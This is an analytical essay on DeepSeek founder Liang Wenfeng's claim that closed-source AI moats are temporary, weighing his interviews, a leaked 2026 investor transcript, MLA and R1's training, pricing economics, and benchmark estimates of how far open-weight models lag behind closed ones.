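# Liang Wenfeng's thesis that closed-source moats are temporary

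## What Liang Wenfeng said in 2023, 2024 and 2026

Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, holds that a company cannot protect itself for long by keeping a disruptive technology secret. His best-known statement of this view is from July 2024, when he told 暗涌 (Waves), a publication of the Chinese business outlet 36Kr, "闭源形成的护城河是短暂的". ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, an annotated translation in a newsletter on China, translates this as "moats created by closed source are temporary". Two months earlier, DeepSeek had released a model with a new attention design, multi-head latent attention (MLA), which cut the memory a model needs. Liang was responding to an interviewer who pointed out that DeepSeek was a business and not a public research institute, suggested that other firms would soon copy MLA, and asked where DeepSeek's moat would come from if it gave such inventions away.

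A moat is whatever keeps competitors from taking a company's customers or profits. Outsiders can use a closed model only through its owner's app or paid interface, and the owner does not release the weights, which are the numbers the model learned in training. An open-weight model is one that anyone can download and run. Liang says "open source" (开源), but companies that release weights usually hold back the training data, so "open-weight" is more exact. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. It can help a company catch up with a closed rival without access to the rival's weights, though Liang does not mention it in the 2024 interview.

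Liang grew up in Zhanjiang, on China's southern coast, and entered Zhejiang University at 17 to study electronic engineering (Fortune, 2025). His money came from High-Flyer (幻方), an algorithmic trading hedge fund that dates from 2015 and had grown past 100 billion yuan by 2021. That year Liang began buying Nvidia graphics processors by the thousand, before the US restricted their export to China. A business partner told the Financial Times that Liang had been a nerdy man with a plan for a 10,000-chip cluster, and that "we didn't take him seriously" (quoted in Fortune, 2025). *The Madness of High-Flyer* (Lily Yu 于丽丽, 2023) reported that High-Flyer built the cluster. In May 2023 the fund named its new large-model company DeepSeek. DeepSeek's stated goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of human mental work.

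Yu's article was the first of two interviews that Liang gave to Waves, which published them on 23 May 2023 and 17 July 2024. Some accounts in English misdate them. Sun (2025), in *What does the man behind DeepSeek want*, puts both in 2023, while a January 2025 Reuters report, which Fidelity carried as *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng puts focus on Chinese innovation*, correctly puts one in 2023 and the other in 2024. The dates matter because DeepSeek's position changed between the interviews. At the time of the first, it had chips and an initial team but had not yet released a model. By July 2024 it had technology worth copying and had set off a price war among China's largest technology companies.

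### The starting point in 2023

Liang gave most of the reasoning behind his sentence about moats in the 2023 interview, though not the sentence itself. When Yu suggested that startups had come too late, Liang replied that neither large firms nor startups could quickly build a technical lead big enough to crush their rivals. He said that OpenAI had shown the way and the whole field rested on published papers and code, so both kinds of company would have their own large language models by 2024 at the latest. Copying was also cheap, he said, because a firm could use public papers and open code to reproduce existing work in a few training runs, or just fine-tune an existing model. Research cost far more because it required all kinds of experiments and comparisons, and more capable people to run them.

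Together these remarks imply that research is a hard way to make a living, since innovating costs more than imitating. Liang told Yu that he probably could not find a commercial reason for basic research, and that curiosity drove it.

Another part of the interview is closer to the answer Liang gave a year later. High-Flyer sold its funds without middlemen, and its two main salespeople were new to the trade. He said many competitors had tried to copy this and none had succeeded, because it worked only in combination with the firm's culture and management. He also thought no one could directly copy the way a company judges the potential of inexperienced recruits and lets them grow.

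Liang's 2023 premise is narrow, though. He expected rivals to catch up because the knowledge was public. That is a good reason to expect convergence in a field where researchers publish their work, but we can't use it to predict what happens when the leading company stops publishing.

### The argument of July 2024

In 2024 Liang extended the claim to companies that do keep their methods secret. His reply to the question about MLA, together with his next few answers, makes a chain:

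1. Secrecy does not stop rivals. OpenAI keeps its models closed and cannot prevent others from gaining on it.
2. DeepSeek therefore places its value in its team. Colleagues grow through the work, accumulate know-how, and form an organisation and a culture that can innovate again. That, Liang says, is the moat.
3. Publishing costs nothing of importance. Engineers take pride in seeing others follow their work, and a company that gives its work away becomes attractive to such people. He calls open source more a cultural act than a commercial one.
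4. Chinese companies should do original research. People often say that Chinese AI is one or two years behind American AI, but for Liang the real gap lies between originality and imitation, and unless that changes China will always follow.

The third step does not quite follow from the first. If secrecy protects an invention for six months, publishing it gives up six months of protection. Publishing loses nothing overall only if six months is too short to matter or the gain in recruits and morale outweighs the loss. Liang asserts this gain without measuring it. When Waves asked how a company with so little publicity could attract the best people, he credited the difficulty of the problems DeepSeek works on, but a closed company can offer hard problems too.

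Liang had a separate reason for calling for originality. He was speaking against the habit, common among Chinese firms at the time, of building applications on the architecture of Llama, Meta's open-weight model. He estimated that the best Chinese work needed about four times as much computing power as the best foreign work for the same result, with a factor of two from model structure and training dynamics and another factor of two from less efficient use of data. A firm pursuing AGI with limited resources had to close that gap itself. He also complained that many Chinese chips fail to develop because their makers lack a technical community and get only second-hand information. This complaint is in tension with his claim that secrecy fails, because if followers learn everything late and second-hand, whoever is at the front has an advantage even when nobody is hiding anything.

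The interviewer also asked whether technology could really put one company ahead of another, since Liang had said before that no absolute technical secrets exist. Liang stood by that remark but added that replication takes time and money. He gave the example of Nvidia's graphics cards, which in theory contain no secrets and are easy to copy. A rival would still have to assemble a team and then chase the next generation, so in ChinaTalk's version "the actual moat remains quite wide".

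The two positions are compatible if hiding a result protects a company only briefly, while the ability to produce the next result before others have absorbed the last one can endure. But then very little in the argument favours openness. OpenAI also has a team, know-how and a culture. If those make a moat for DeepSeek, they ought to make one for OpenAI, and even imperfect secrecy would add some months of protection. Liang gives a reason to think that secrecy alone is a poor defence, but he does not show that closed companies have no other defence.

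### Three readings of the claim

The translation of Liang's sentence affects what would count as evidence against it. ChinaTalk uses "temporary", while Cosmia Nebula, whose translations of both interviews appear on the writer Gwern's website, uses "short-lived". Nebula's version is closer to the Chinese word, 短暂, which means brief. A closed-source lead of several years would refute the claim that moats are brief, or at least badly weaken it, but would be consistent with the claim that they are temporary. Liang doesn't specify how long a moat would last. He also limits the claim to disruptive technologies, without explaining when a technology stops being disruptive.

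With the following sentence, about OpenAI, both translations are too weak. They have others "catching up". The Chinese verb is 赶超, which joins catching up with overtaking. (Nebula also reverses the later question about technology, with "bridge the gap" where the interviewer asked whether technology could open one, and so hides the difficulty that Liang was responding to.)

The claim can mean at least three things:

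- (a) Rivals soon match any given closed model.
- (b) Closed companies lose the leading position.
- (c) Closed companies lose their profits.

Claims about matching, leadership and profits each need their own evidence. Matching is measured by lag, the number of months between a closed model reaching a level of ability and an open-weight model reaching the same level. Leadership depends on who has the frontier models, the most capable in existence at a given time. Profits depend on revenue and margins. One claim could be true without the others. For example, open-weight models might match every closed model half a year late, indefinitely, while closed companies stayed ahead and collected nearly all the money.

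Liang's 2024 remarks most firmly support the claim that competitors can match closed companies. They also give some support to the claim that closed companies will lose their lead, because 赶超 includes the sense "overtake" and Liang says later in the interview that OpenAI is not a god and cannot always be in front. But the company that passes OpenAI may also be closed, so this is a prediction about OpenAI, not about closed companies in general. The word "moat" is almost the only support for the claim about profits, and elsewhere in the interview Liang leans the other way, observing that America's most profitable companies are high-tech firms that built up their strength over a long time.

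### The investor transcript of 2026

The next long statement attributed to Liang was leaked. In July 2026 a 42-page PDF spread on Chinese social media, presented as the record of a closed meeting between Liang and investors. The meeting was part of DeepSeek's first outside fundraising, which Sinocism, a newsletter on China, puts at more than 50 billion yuan. Yao Yun 姚赟 (2026) examined the document in *这份42页的PDF，确实很“梁文锋”* ("This 42-page PDF really is very Liang Wenfeng"). According to the PDF's notes, the recording dates from 20 May and lasts about 3 hours 44 minutes, and the text was compiled on 16 July. Speech recognition produced the transcript, an AI tool tidied it, and the speakers are not labelled. Yao searched for the audio and found none.

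DeepSeek has not confirmed the document, as Feng (2026) noted in the South China Morning Post. But in *梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？*, Li Lei 李蕾 and Wen Menghua 温梦华 (2026) report that an institution that had invested in DeepSeek told them the meeting took place in May and the content was genuine. DeepSeek did not answer their questions before publication. Yao also points to a Bloomberg Law report of 22 May, two months before the leak, in which unnamed sources described Liang restating his commitment to open source and AGI at one or more investor meetings. *梁文锋四小时投资人会议上都说了什么？* (elsewhere, 2026) collects 52 remarks from the meeting and cautions that the wording may differ slightly from the original. The remarks agree with the PDF in substance, although the collection may be based on the same file.

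So the gist is probably sound, but the wording is too unreliable for an argument to rest on a single phrase or figure. At one point Liang refers to a DeepSeek model as "DDCP", which Yao suspects is a recognition error. The copy on the financial site Gelonghui has "one of our models" instead, replaces a competitor's name with asterisks, and adds the speaker labels that the PDF lacked. The copy in 虎嗅 (Huxiu)'s *梁文锋投资者交流会* (2026), which opens with a warning about errors, has Liang discussing "not open-sourcing" (不开源这个事) where Gelonghui has "open-sourcing". Gelonghui's version fits the context better, because the passage is about what DeepSeek gives up for others' benefit. But Gelonghui also has Liang calling Anthropic's recent lead over OpenAI 极端性, "extreme", which is almost certainly a mishearing of 阶段性, "a passing phase".

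In the transcript, Liang repeats much of what he said in 2024. He sees no benefit in closed models and expects DeepSeek to release even its strongest model. He considers keeping the team stable the company's greatest core interest, perhaps its only one. He also expects Anthropic's first-mover advantage in coding agents to disappear soon.

In 2024 Liang said China's real gap was between originality and imitation, but in 2026 he attributes nearly every difference, including talent, to computing resources. He says Nvidia's wide moat is now dissolving quickly because new programming tools and AI itself make it much easier to replace CUDA, the software that ties developers to Nvidia's chips. He is also more modest about overtaking American companies than the verb 赶超 ("catch up and surpass") suggested. He says DeepSeek may pass them in some areas, but that overtaking them across the board is unrealistic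 while their computing power is on a different order of magnitude. He expects OpenAI and Google, which both keep their strongest models closed, to keep alternating in the lead.

He is far more explicit about profits than before. He flatly denies that model companies can take most of the profits from AI, arguing that they differ from one another only in time and cost. This is close to reading (c), except that he applies it to every company that makes large models, including DeepSeek.

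## The case that closed leads do not last

DeepSeek gave away multi-head latent attention, and other companies copied it, as the interviewer from Waves had suggested they would.

### MLA and the price war

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To choose the next token, each of its attention "heads" compares a query from the current token with a key for every earlier token, then draws on the values of the tokens that match best. To avoid recomputing those keys and values at every step, the model stores them in a key-value cache. The cache's size is proportional to the length of the text times the number of layers, heads and numbers per head (*Explicit Multi-head Attention for Inter-head Interaction in Large Language Models*, 2026). On long texts, the cache limits how many users one chip can serve.

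MLA stores a compressed version instead. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the equations, which in simplified form come to this:

1. The model multiplies each token's internal vector h by a matrix D to get a much shorter vector, c = Dh, and caches c.
2. Each head has a matrix U that can expand c into that head's key, and another that can expand it into a value.
3. In practice the model can skip the expansion. Since q · (Uc) equals (Uᵀq) · c, it can transform the query q once and compare it directly with every cached c.
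4. Models usually mark a token's position by rotating its key, which would break the shortcut in step 3. MLA therefore caches one small extra key per token, which all the heads share, to carry the position.

According to *NVFP4-MLA* (2026), V3 stores 576 numbers per token in each layer, 512 for the compressed vector c and 64 for an extra key. Ordinary attention would store a key and a value of 128 numbers each for all 128 heads, or 2 × 128 × 128 = 32,768. For a text of 128,000 tokens, at two bytes per number over 61 layers, V3 therefore needs roughly 9 gigabytes instead of 510.

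But few companies would have built the 510-gigabyte version. Llama 3's 70-billion-parameter model already shared each key among eight heads and cached 2,048 numbers per layer, so MLA's saving over common practice was closer to fourfold. In its V2 paper of May 2024, DeepSeek reported a cache 93.3% smaller than its previous large model's and a maximum output speed 5.76 times as high. V2 also stored each cached number in fewer bits, so MLA accounts for only part of that gain.

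DeepSeek passed the savings on by pricing V2 at 1 yuan per million tokens, which ChinaTalk's translation puts at about a seventh of the cost of Llama 3 70B and a seventieth of the cost of GPT-4 Turbo. Zhipu (now Z.ai) followed five days later, though Liang says it cut the price of only an entry-level product. He says ByteDance was the first to match DeepSeek's price on a flagship model, after which the other large companies joined in. Liang said DeepSeek still made a small profit at that price, while the large companies had much higher costs and were subsidising their users.

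The price war is decent evidence that keeping a model closed does not protect profits when a cheap open-weight substitute exists. ByteDance kept its flagship's weights secret and had to cut its price anyway. But ByteDance did not need costs as low as DeepSeek's to match its price, because its other businesses could cover the loss.

Rivals took longer to adopt the design. Moonshot AI, another Chinese startup, used MLA in Kimi K2 in July 2025, and Z.ai used it with a later DeepSeek attention method in GLM-5 in February 2026. Because DeepSeek had published MLA, rivals' use of it isn't evidence of whether secrets leak, but it is relevant to Liang's claim that DeepSeek loses nothing by publishing. The Express Tribune's *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit* (2026), a Reuters report, names Moonshot and Z.ai among the competitors that were putting growing pressure on DeepSeek before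 it decided to take outside money.

### R1 and the secret of o1

OpenAI's o1-preview is a good test of whether secrecy protects a lead, because OpenAI tried to keep parts of its work secret. Released on 12 September 2024, o1-preview was the first widely available model that reasoned at length before answering, and it was much better than earlier models at mathematics and code. OpenAI showed users only a summary of the reasoning and cited competitive advantage as one reason for hiding the rest. It also did not publish the training method.

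DeepSeek released R1, with weights and a paper, on 20 January 2025, about 4.3 months later. In the paper, Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), compared it with the stronger version of o1 that OpenAI had released in December:

| Test | o1 (December 2024) | R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 79.2 | 79.8 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 96.4 | 97.3 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 48.9 | 49.2 |
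| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 75.7 | 71.5 |
| Aider-Polyglot (code editing) | 61.7 | 53.3 |
| SimpleQA (factual recall) | 47.0 | 30.1 |

R1 matched o1 on mathematics and some coding tests but fell well short on factual recall. On GPQA it scored slightly below even o1-preview, for which OpenAI had reported 73.3. The o1 scores are OpenAI's own, because DeepSeek had difficulty accessing the model from mainland China.

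DeepSeek's method was surprisingly simple. It started from V3-Base, the version of V3 that had only learned to predict text, and gave it questions with checkable answers. For each question the model wrote 16 attempts. A program checked whether each answer was right and in the required format, and the training algorithm, GRPO, scored each attempt against the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

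Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are correct and format plays no part. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct attempt scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The algorithm makes the correct attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 succeed or all fail, the model learns nothing from that question. Older methods train a second model of similar size to estimate how good each attempt is, and GRPO saves that computation.

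After 10,400 steps of this training, R1-Zero's score on AIME had risen from 15.6% to 77.9%. Without being shown how to reason, the model began to write longer answers, check its work and try other approaches. But its answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese with English. To make the final R1, DeepSeek fine-tuned V3-Base on a few thousand readable examples and ran more reinforcement learning with a reward for keeping to one language. DeepSeek used the resulting model to generate about 600,000 correct reasoning samples, added about 200,000 samples of other kinds, fine-tuned again, and finished with another round of reinforcement learning.

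R1-Zero makes the episode good evidence for Liang's thesis. OpenAI had hidden the text of o1's reasoning, which rivals might have used as training data, but DeepSeek found a way for a model to generate its own training data. OpenAI couldn't hide that its approach worked, because it had to announce this to sell the product, and the announcement showed every other lab which approach to pursue.

R1 was not wholly independent of OpenAI, however. The *DeepSeek-R1* paper acknowledges that V3-Base's web data contained many answers written by OpenAI models, but denies that DeepSeek deliberately added any in the last phase of pre-training. OpenAI has accused DeepSeek of distillation. OpenAI had also already announced o1's successor, o3, in December. R1 is therefore much better evidence that rivals soon match a given closed model than that closed companies lose the lead.

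### What the cheap training run cost

DeepSeek put the cost of training V3, the model underneath R1, at about $6 million, and many people took R1 to show that catching up costs that much. DeepSeek counted 2.788 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips, nearly all of them for the initial training on text, and multiplied by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour to get $5.576 million. R1 added 147,000 hours, or $294,000.

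DeepSeek's reported training time for V3 is credible. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) estimates from general formulas that a model like V3 should need about 2.5 million hours, close to the reported figure, and concludes that the architecture does not evade the known scaling laws. DeepSeek was efficient, but its methods do not remove the need for large amounts of compute.

The figure also covers only the final run. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* says the figure excludes earlier research and the experiments on architecture, algorithms and data, which is the work that Liang says makes research more expensive than copying. It leaves out salaries and the cost of owning a cluster of 2,048 H800s as well. A company with $6 million and no team could not have made V3, so the figure is weak evidence of how cheaply a newcomer could catch up.

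### Who changed their minds

Nvidia's shares fell 17% on 27 January 2025, reducing its market value by nearly $600 billion, as investors wondered whether AI would need as many chips as they had assumed.

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, wrote that R1 showed that "open source models are surpassing proprietary ones", not that China was overtaking America. He pointed out that DeepSeek had built on open work, including Meta's, and that others could now build on DeepSeek's. "Surpassing" was too strong, given the scores above, and Meta had its own open-weight models to promote.

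Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had the opposite interest, which makes his concession stronger evidence. Answering questions on Reddit on 31 January, he said he personally thought OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" on open source, though not all his colleagues agreed and it was not their highest priority. In the same session he said that OpenAI would produce better models but "maintain less of a lead" than in previous years. The second remark got less attention but is much closer to Liang's claim.

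Baidu's stated position changed the most. In April 2024 its chief executive, Robin Li, argued that open models would fall further and further behind. In February 2025 Baidu announced that it would open its Ernie 4.5 models, and Li told investors that Baidu had learned from DeepSeek that opening the best models can greatly help adoption. Baidu released the weights on 30 June. On 5 August OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019, and said that the larger of the two came close to its o4-mini on reasoning tests.

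The models these companies opened matter more than their statements. OpenAI released GPT-5, a stronger closed model, two days after gpt-oss. Baidu launched Ernie 5.0 that November only through its own services. Both kept their newest work closed and gave away models near a level that open-weight rivals had already reached, where secrecy no longer brought much advantage. That fits Liang's view that a closed moat is temporary, but it also suggests that both companies still thought a temporary moat was worth having.

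### The ten-month price

Liang argues in the leaked 2026 investor transcript that a company that matches a rival's model can also take its profits, and he explains how DeepSeek can give away its weights and still make money. He repeats the central figure many times, so the speech recognition probably got it right.

DeepSeek sets its price so that a batch of servers earns back its purchase cost in about ten months. If the servers last five years, that price is about six times the hardware cost of serving each token. The difference has to cover electricity, staff and the research behind the model.

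Any company can download DeepSeek's weights and sell access to them. But DeepSeek charges about six times its hardware cost, c, so another host can make money at that price only if its own cost is below 6c. Liang says that none can manage this. He thinks even Alibaba or Tencent would have costs several times DeepSeek's. On this view, open weights do no harm to a company that is content to charge 6c, but they would ruin the business of one that wanted to charge 100c, because a host with costs of 20c could easily undercut it.

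The same logic applies to closed companies, although Liang does not say so explicitly. Once an open-weight model matches a closed one, customers who need only that level of ability can go to the cheapest host, and the closed company can no longer charge 100c for it. Its high margin on any level of ability therefore lasts about as long as the lag. This is probably the best version of the thesis, because it connects R1 to profits. The closed company can still charge what it likes for abilities that no open-weight model has yet.

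The numbers are less certain than Liang makes them sound. A host whose costs are k times DeepSeek's needs 10k months to recover its hardware costs at DeepSeek's price. If the hardware lasts five years, DeepSeek's price is six times its cost. A host with four times DeepSeek's costs would then recover its hardware costs in 40 months and have 20 months of profit left. It could charge five times DeepSeek's cost, undercut DeepSeek and still make money, before its other expenses. If the hardware lasts only three years, DeepSeek's price is 3.6 times its cost, and the same host would never recover its hardware costs at that price. So the barrier depends on whether "several times" means three or seven, and on how soon the chips become obsolete. The host also has one large advantage, because it pays nothing to develop the model.

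In March 2025, DeepSeek disclosed that serving V3 and R1 for a day cost $87,072, against theoretical revenue of $562,027, according to Capital Brief's *China's DeepSeek reveals massive 'theoretical' margins*. The theoretical revenue was about 6.5 times the cost. The cost figure assumes an average of 1,814 H800 GPUs at $2 an hour each, based on the node count reported by The Decoder, an AI news site. Actual revenue was "substantially lower" because DeepSeek charged for only some of its services.

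A newer figure implies a wider margin. Riley (2026) reports in *DeepSeek open-sources DeepInfer, the inference framework behind its production services* that DeepSeek's revenue at off-peak prices is $38 per chip per hour. Over ten months, or about 7,300 hours, a chip that was always busy would earn about $277,000, far more than a current Nvidia chip and its share of a server normally cost. The chips may often be idle, but if they aren't, DeepSeek recovers the cost of its hardware in much less than ten months, and less efficient rivals could also make money at its prices. A host that got only a quarter of DeepSeek's output from the same chips would still take in $9.50 per chip per hour. Newer chips cost more to rent than the $2 an hour DeepSeek assumed for an H800, but that host would lose money only if the rent were nearly five times as high.

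Hosts such as DeepInfra and Baseten do sell DeepSeek's models. DeepInfra says it served V4 on the day of release and then got four times the performance by moving to newer chips. Baseten warns that V4 Pro is hard to deploy, partly because its 1.6 trillion parameters need so much memory. The difficulty seems to shrink fast. Shan, Quilici and Chen (2026), in *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time*, announced a hundredfold improvement in serving performance within 26 days. A gain that large mostly reflects a poor starting point, but it still suggests that a rival's high early costs may not last. Some customers will also pay a host more than DeepSeek charges to keep their data out of China, and for them Liang's comparison of costs is irrelevant.

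### Giving away the serving software

On 20 October 2026 DeepSeek released DeepInfer, the software that runs its own service. The release looks odd if DeepSeek's protection is that it serves its models more cheaply than anyone else. DeepInfer includes a method that nearly halves the computation needed to read a prompt, and another in which a small model drafts several tokens ahead and the main model checks only the most likely ones. DeepSeek says this selective checking raises throughput by 4% to 7%. It also released a component that makes other hosts' services behave like its own API, and promised to publish the serving code for future models, according to Global Times' *DeepSeek announces open-sourcing inference framework DeepInfer to reduce compute costs, energy consumption* (2026).

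This should lower rivals' costs and so weaken the barrier, but it is hard to say by how much because DeepSeek did not release all of the code. Riley notes that it withheld the parts that manage the key-value cache and balance load across machines, saying they are too closely tied to its internal systems, though it did publish a description of how they work. Operators must also set up separate machines to process prompts and generate answers. The smallest deployment that DeepSeek calls efficient needs 128 chips, and at first DeepInfer ran only one model, V4.1-Flash. A large cloud company could handle all this in a few months, but a small host may not have enough traffic to keep 128 chips busy.

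Liang had said in May that he wanted others to deploy DeepSeek's models well and worried only that they would fail to. He thinks the obstacle is organisation, because small companies lack the people to bring costs down and large ones struggle to coordinate theirs. If he is right, DeepSeek gives up little by releasing the code. Gao Xi, a DeepSeek engineer, gave a different justification in Yicai Global's *DeepSeek Open-Sources New Inference Framework to Help AGI Arrive Faster* (2026), arguing that the real opponent is time and that nobody will care which company built AGI once it exists. That may well be sincere, but it only explains why DeepSeek might not mind losing business, and investors might have wanted a reason to expect the company to keep it.

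### Beating rivals by wanting less

The pricing argument rests on a more general claim. Liang told the investors that if a company aims to collect 5% of the world's GDP from AI, a rival satisfied with 1% will beat it, and one satisfied with 0.1% will beat them both. He thinks OpenAI set out to monopolise the field and will keep meeting challengers who want less, many of them Chinese.

Liang acknowledges that a company that takes too little cannot survive. He also says elsewhere in the transcript that DeepSeek could double its price and sell almost as many tokens, which is hard to square with his argument. If so, its customers are not very sensitive to price, and a rival could not win many of them by charging less. The claim fits his argument only if DeepSeek is so cheap that it would still beat the alternatives at double the price, in which case its advantage comes from low cost rather than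 modest ambition.

The claim also assumes that both companies can offer comparable models. Liang estimates that training a model as large as the biggest American ones would take about 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, not counting those needed for research, and says that DeepSeek could not afford to train and run one even if it spent everything it had raised. A company that keeps its prices low has less to spend on such chips, and its rivals can keep charging more for what their larger models can do.

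## The case that closed leads can last, and how large the gap is

Dario Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, one of the American companies whose models DeepSeek has had to chase. In his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, published within days of R1's release, he argued that DeepSeek had gained less ground than people thought and that a temporary lead in AI might become a lasting one.

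### Keeping pace without gaining

Amodei argues that models get steadily better as companies spend more on training, and that new ideas keep lowering the cost of reaching any given level, by a factor he guesses is about four a year. Companies spend the savings on training more capable models because those models are worth so much. A follower that reaches last year's level for a quarter of last year's cost has therefore only kept up with the trend.

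Amodei thinks V3 fits this pattern. Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet nine to twelve months earlier for "a few $10M's". A year of ordinary progress would cut the cost of training such a model to about a quarter, and he judges V3 to be worse than Sonnet by an amount equivalent to another factor of two in training cost, so V3 should have cost about an eighth as much. If Sonnet cost $30 million, that would be $3.75 million, less than the $5.6 million DeepSeek reported. He concludes that DeepSeek came close to American models 7 to 10 months older for a good deal less money, and that this was impressive engineering in line with the existing trend.

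Only Anthropic knows what Sonnet cost, and the factor of two is a competitor's estimate. But even if Amodei is right, DeepSeek came close to a closed model in under a year, much as Liang would expect. Amodei's argument counts against the stronger claim that followers will catch up with the leaders and overtake them.

Amodei was less impressed by R1. Companies were then spending so little on reinforcement learning for reasoning that going from $100,000 to $1 million brought huge gains, and anyone with a strong base model could produce something like o1. He expected this period to end quickly as the leaders raised their spending to hundreds of millions of dollars and then billions.

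Amodei raised the possibility that a lead could last because AI systems can help to build better AI systems, so whoever is ahead would improve faster. He was writing about the United States and China in a world where China cannot get millions of chips, not about closed and open models. The same mechanism could work for a closed company, but a follower that can rent the leader's best model gets much of the same speed-up. The lead therefore compounds only if the leader keeps that model to itself.

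### A lead of months, constantly renewed

A closed company may not need a lasting lead to make money. If it always releases a better model before an open-weight model matches its current one, it always has a product that nobody else can offer.

Anthropic's sales suggest that this works. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), published by the research firm SemiAnalysis, puts the company's annualised revenue above $65 billion in August 2026 and dates nearly all of the growth from the general release of its coding agent, Claude Code, in May 2025. The paper also claims that "no one actually used R1 to do any economically valuable work", referring to the model that had frightened investors in January 2025. That is surely an exaggeration, but R1's test scores clearly did not bring in anything like Anthropic's revenue. OpenAI and Anthropic have been releasing a model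 every 51 days on average, so by the time an open-weight model matches one of theirs five months later, they have usually released two or three newer ones.

Companies that give their weights away earn far less than closed ones. Z.ai's 2025 revenue was $105 million, according to *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the US government. In the leaked 2026 transcript, Liang tells investors that DeepSeek could well reach annualised revenue of several hundred million dollars. A year's sales and an annualised rate are different measures, but the gap with closed companies is more than a hundredfold.

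People use open-weight models heavily but don't pay much for them, which is roughly what the pricing argument predicts. Fireworks, which hosts these models, processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day, twice the volume of OpenAI's API at the end of March.

It is less clear how much of Anthropic's revenue depends on secrecy. Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored higher than Claude Fable 5 on the tests Cloutier and colleagues chose, but they still prefer Fable for their own work, partly because of the products Anthropic has built around it. Those products would still be an advantage even if Anthropic published Fable's weights. Revenue also doesn't measure profit, because each new lead requires another expensive training run.

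### Measuring the lag

Estimates of how far open models lag behind closed ones range from three to ten months. Many come from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress and collects its results in *Open-weight models*. Governments have made others. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, and the British government's AI Security Institute tested models' hacking skills in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026).

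| Measurement | What it covers | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General index | 3 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General index | 4 |
| 17 benchmarks, spring 2026 | Nine public tests | 4–6 |
| 17 benchmarks, spring 2026 | Eight private tests | 8–10 |
| CAISI, May 2026 | General ability, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General ability, GLM-5.2 | 6 |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking, GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro | 4–7 |
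| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Reasoning about furniture assembly | 7 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking, GLM-5.3 | 6–7 |

Epoch AI's general index combines results from many benchmarks on one scale, where GPT-5 scores 150. Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, slightly below the 153.5 of Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro, which was five months older. The average gap to the frontier was 7 points in the first study and 8 in the second, about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

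The rise from three months to four is too small to mean much. Epoch AI re-estimates old scores as new results arrive, and OpenAI's o3 went from 144 to 147 between the two studies while GPT-5 stayed at 150. The margins of error are also wide, running from 148 to 159 for Kimi K2.6 and from 155 to 166 for GPT-5.5.

To produce the figures for the 17 benchmarks, the researchers set thresholds on each test, usually five percentage points apart. They then measured the time between the first closed model crossing each threshold and the first open-weight model doing so. Across about 110 of these measurements, the gap was smallest around January 2025, when R1 came out, and has grown since. This somewhat supports Amodei's claim that R1 appeared when catching up was unusually easy.

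CAISI treats models as students and benchmark tasks as exam questions. Each model i has an ability θᵢ and each task j has a difficulty δⱼ, and the chance of success is

P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

CAISI estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty by finding the values that best fit all the results, then rescales ability so that 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were about 14 times as high. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time. V4 Pro's score was similar to that of GPT-5, which was eight months older.

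For the hacking tests, AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. AISI also had models attack a simulated company network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5 on that task, and Opus 4.5 was nearly seven months older. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it has few such simulations.

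### Why the numbers differ

DeepSeek's own figures for V4 Pro implied a lag of about two months rather than eight. CAISI also found V4 Pro close behind GPT-5.5 on public mathematics and science tests. V4 Pro scored 97% to GPT-5.5's 100% on one mathematics test, and 90% to 96% on GPQA Diamond. But it scored 44% to 78% on a private test of translating code between programming languages, and 46% to 79% on a largely private test of abstract reasoning. Developers can train on public tests, or on tasks very like them, which probably explains much of the difference between public and private results.

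Privacy doesn't fully explain the difference, because V4 Pro also did badly on CAISI's public hacking challenges, scoring 32% against 71%. The mathematics tests had become so easy that they barely distinguished the two models. DeepSeek had also chosen which results to report, while CAISI had committed to its tests in advance.

Faulty hosting could instead exaggerate the gap. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often avoid Chinese companies' own services and run the models through other hosts, whose mistakes can lower the scores. But CAISI ran V4 Pro on cloud servers it controlled, checked its set-up by reproducing one of DeepSeek's published scores, and still found a lag of eight months, so bad hosting is unlikely to account for most of the gap. Some private tests may also favor closed models, because OpenAI had access to part of FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems.

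The lag also depends on what counts as catching up. By the stopwatch method, R1 caught up with o1-preview after 4.3 months. Cloutier and colleagues average several tests, and by that average R1 was still 12 points behind. They count the gap as closed only with the updated R1 of May 2025, which came out 8.5 months after o1-preview.

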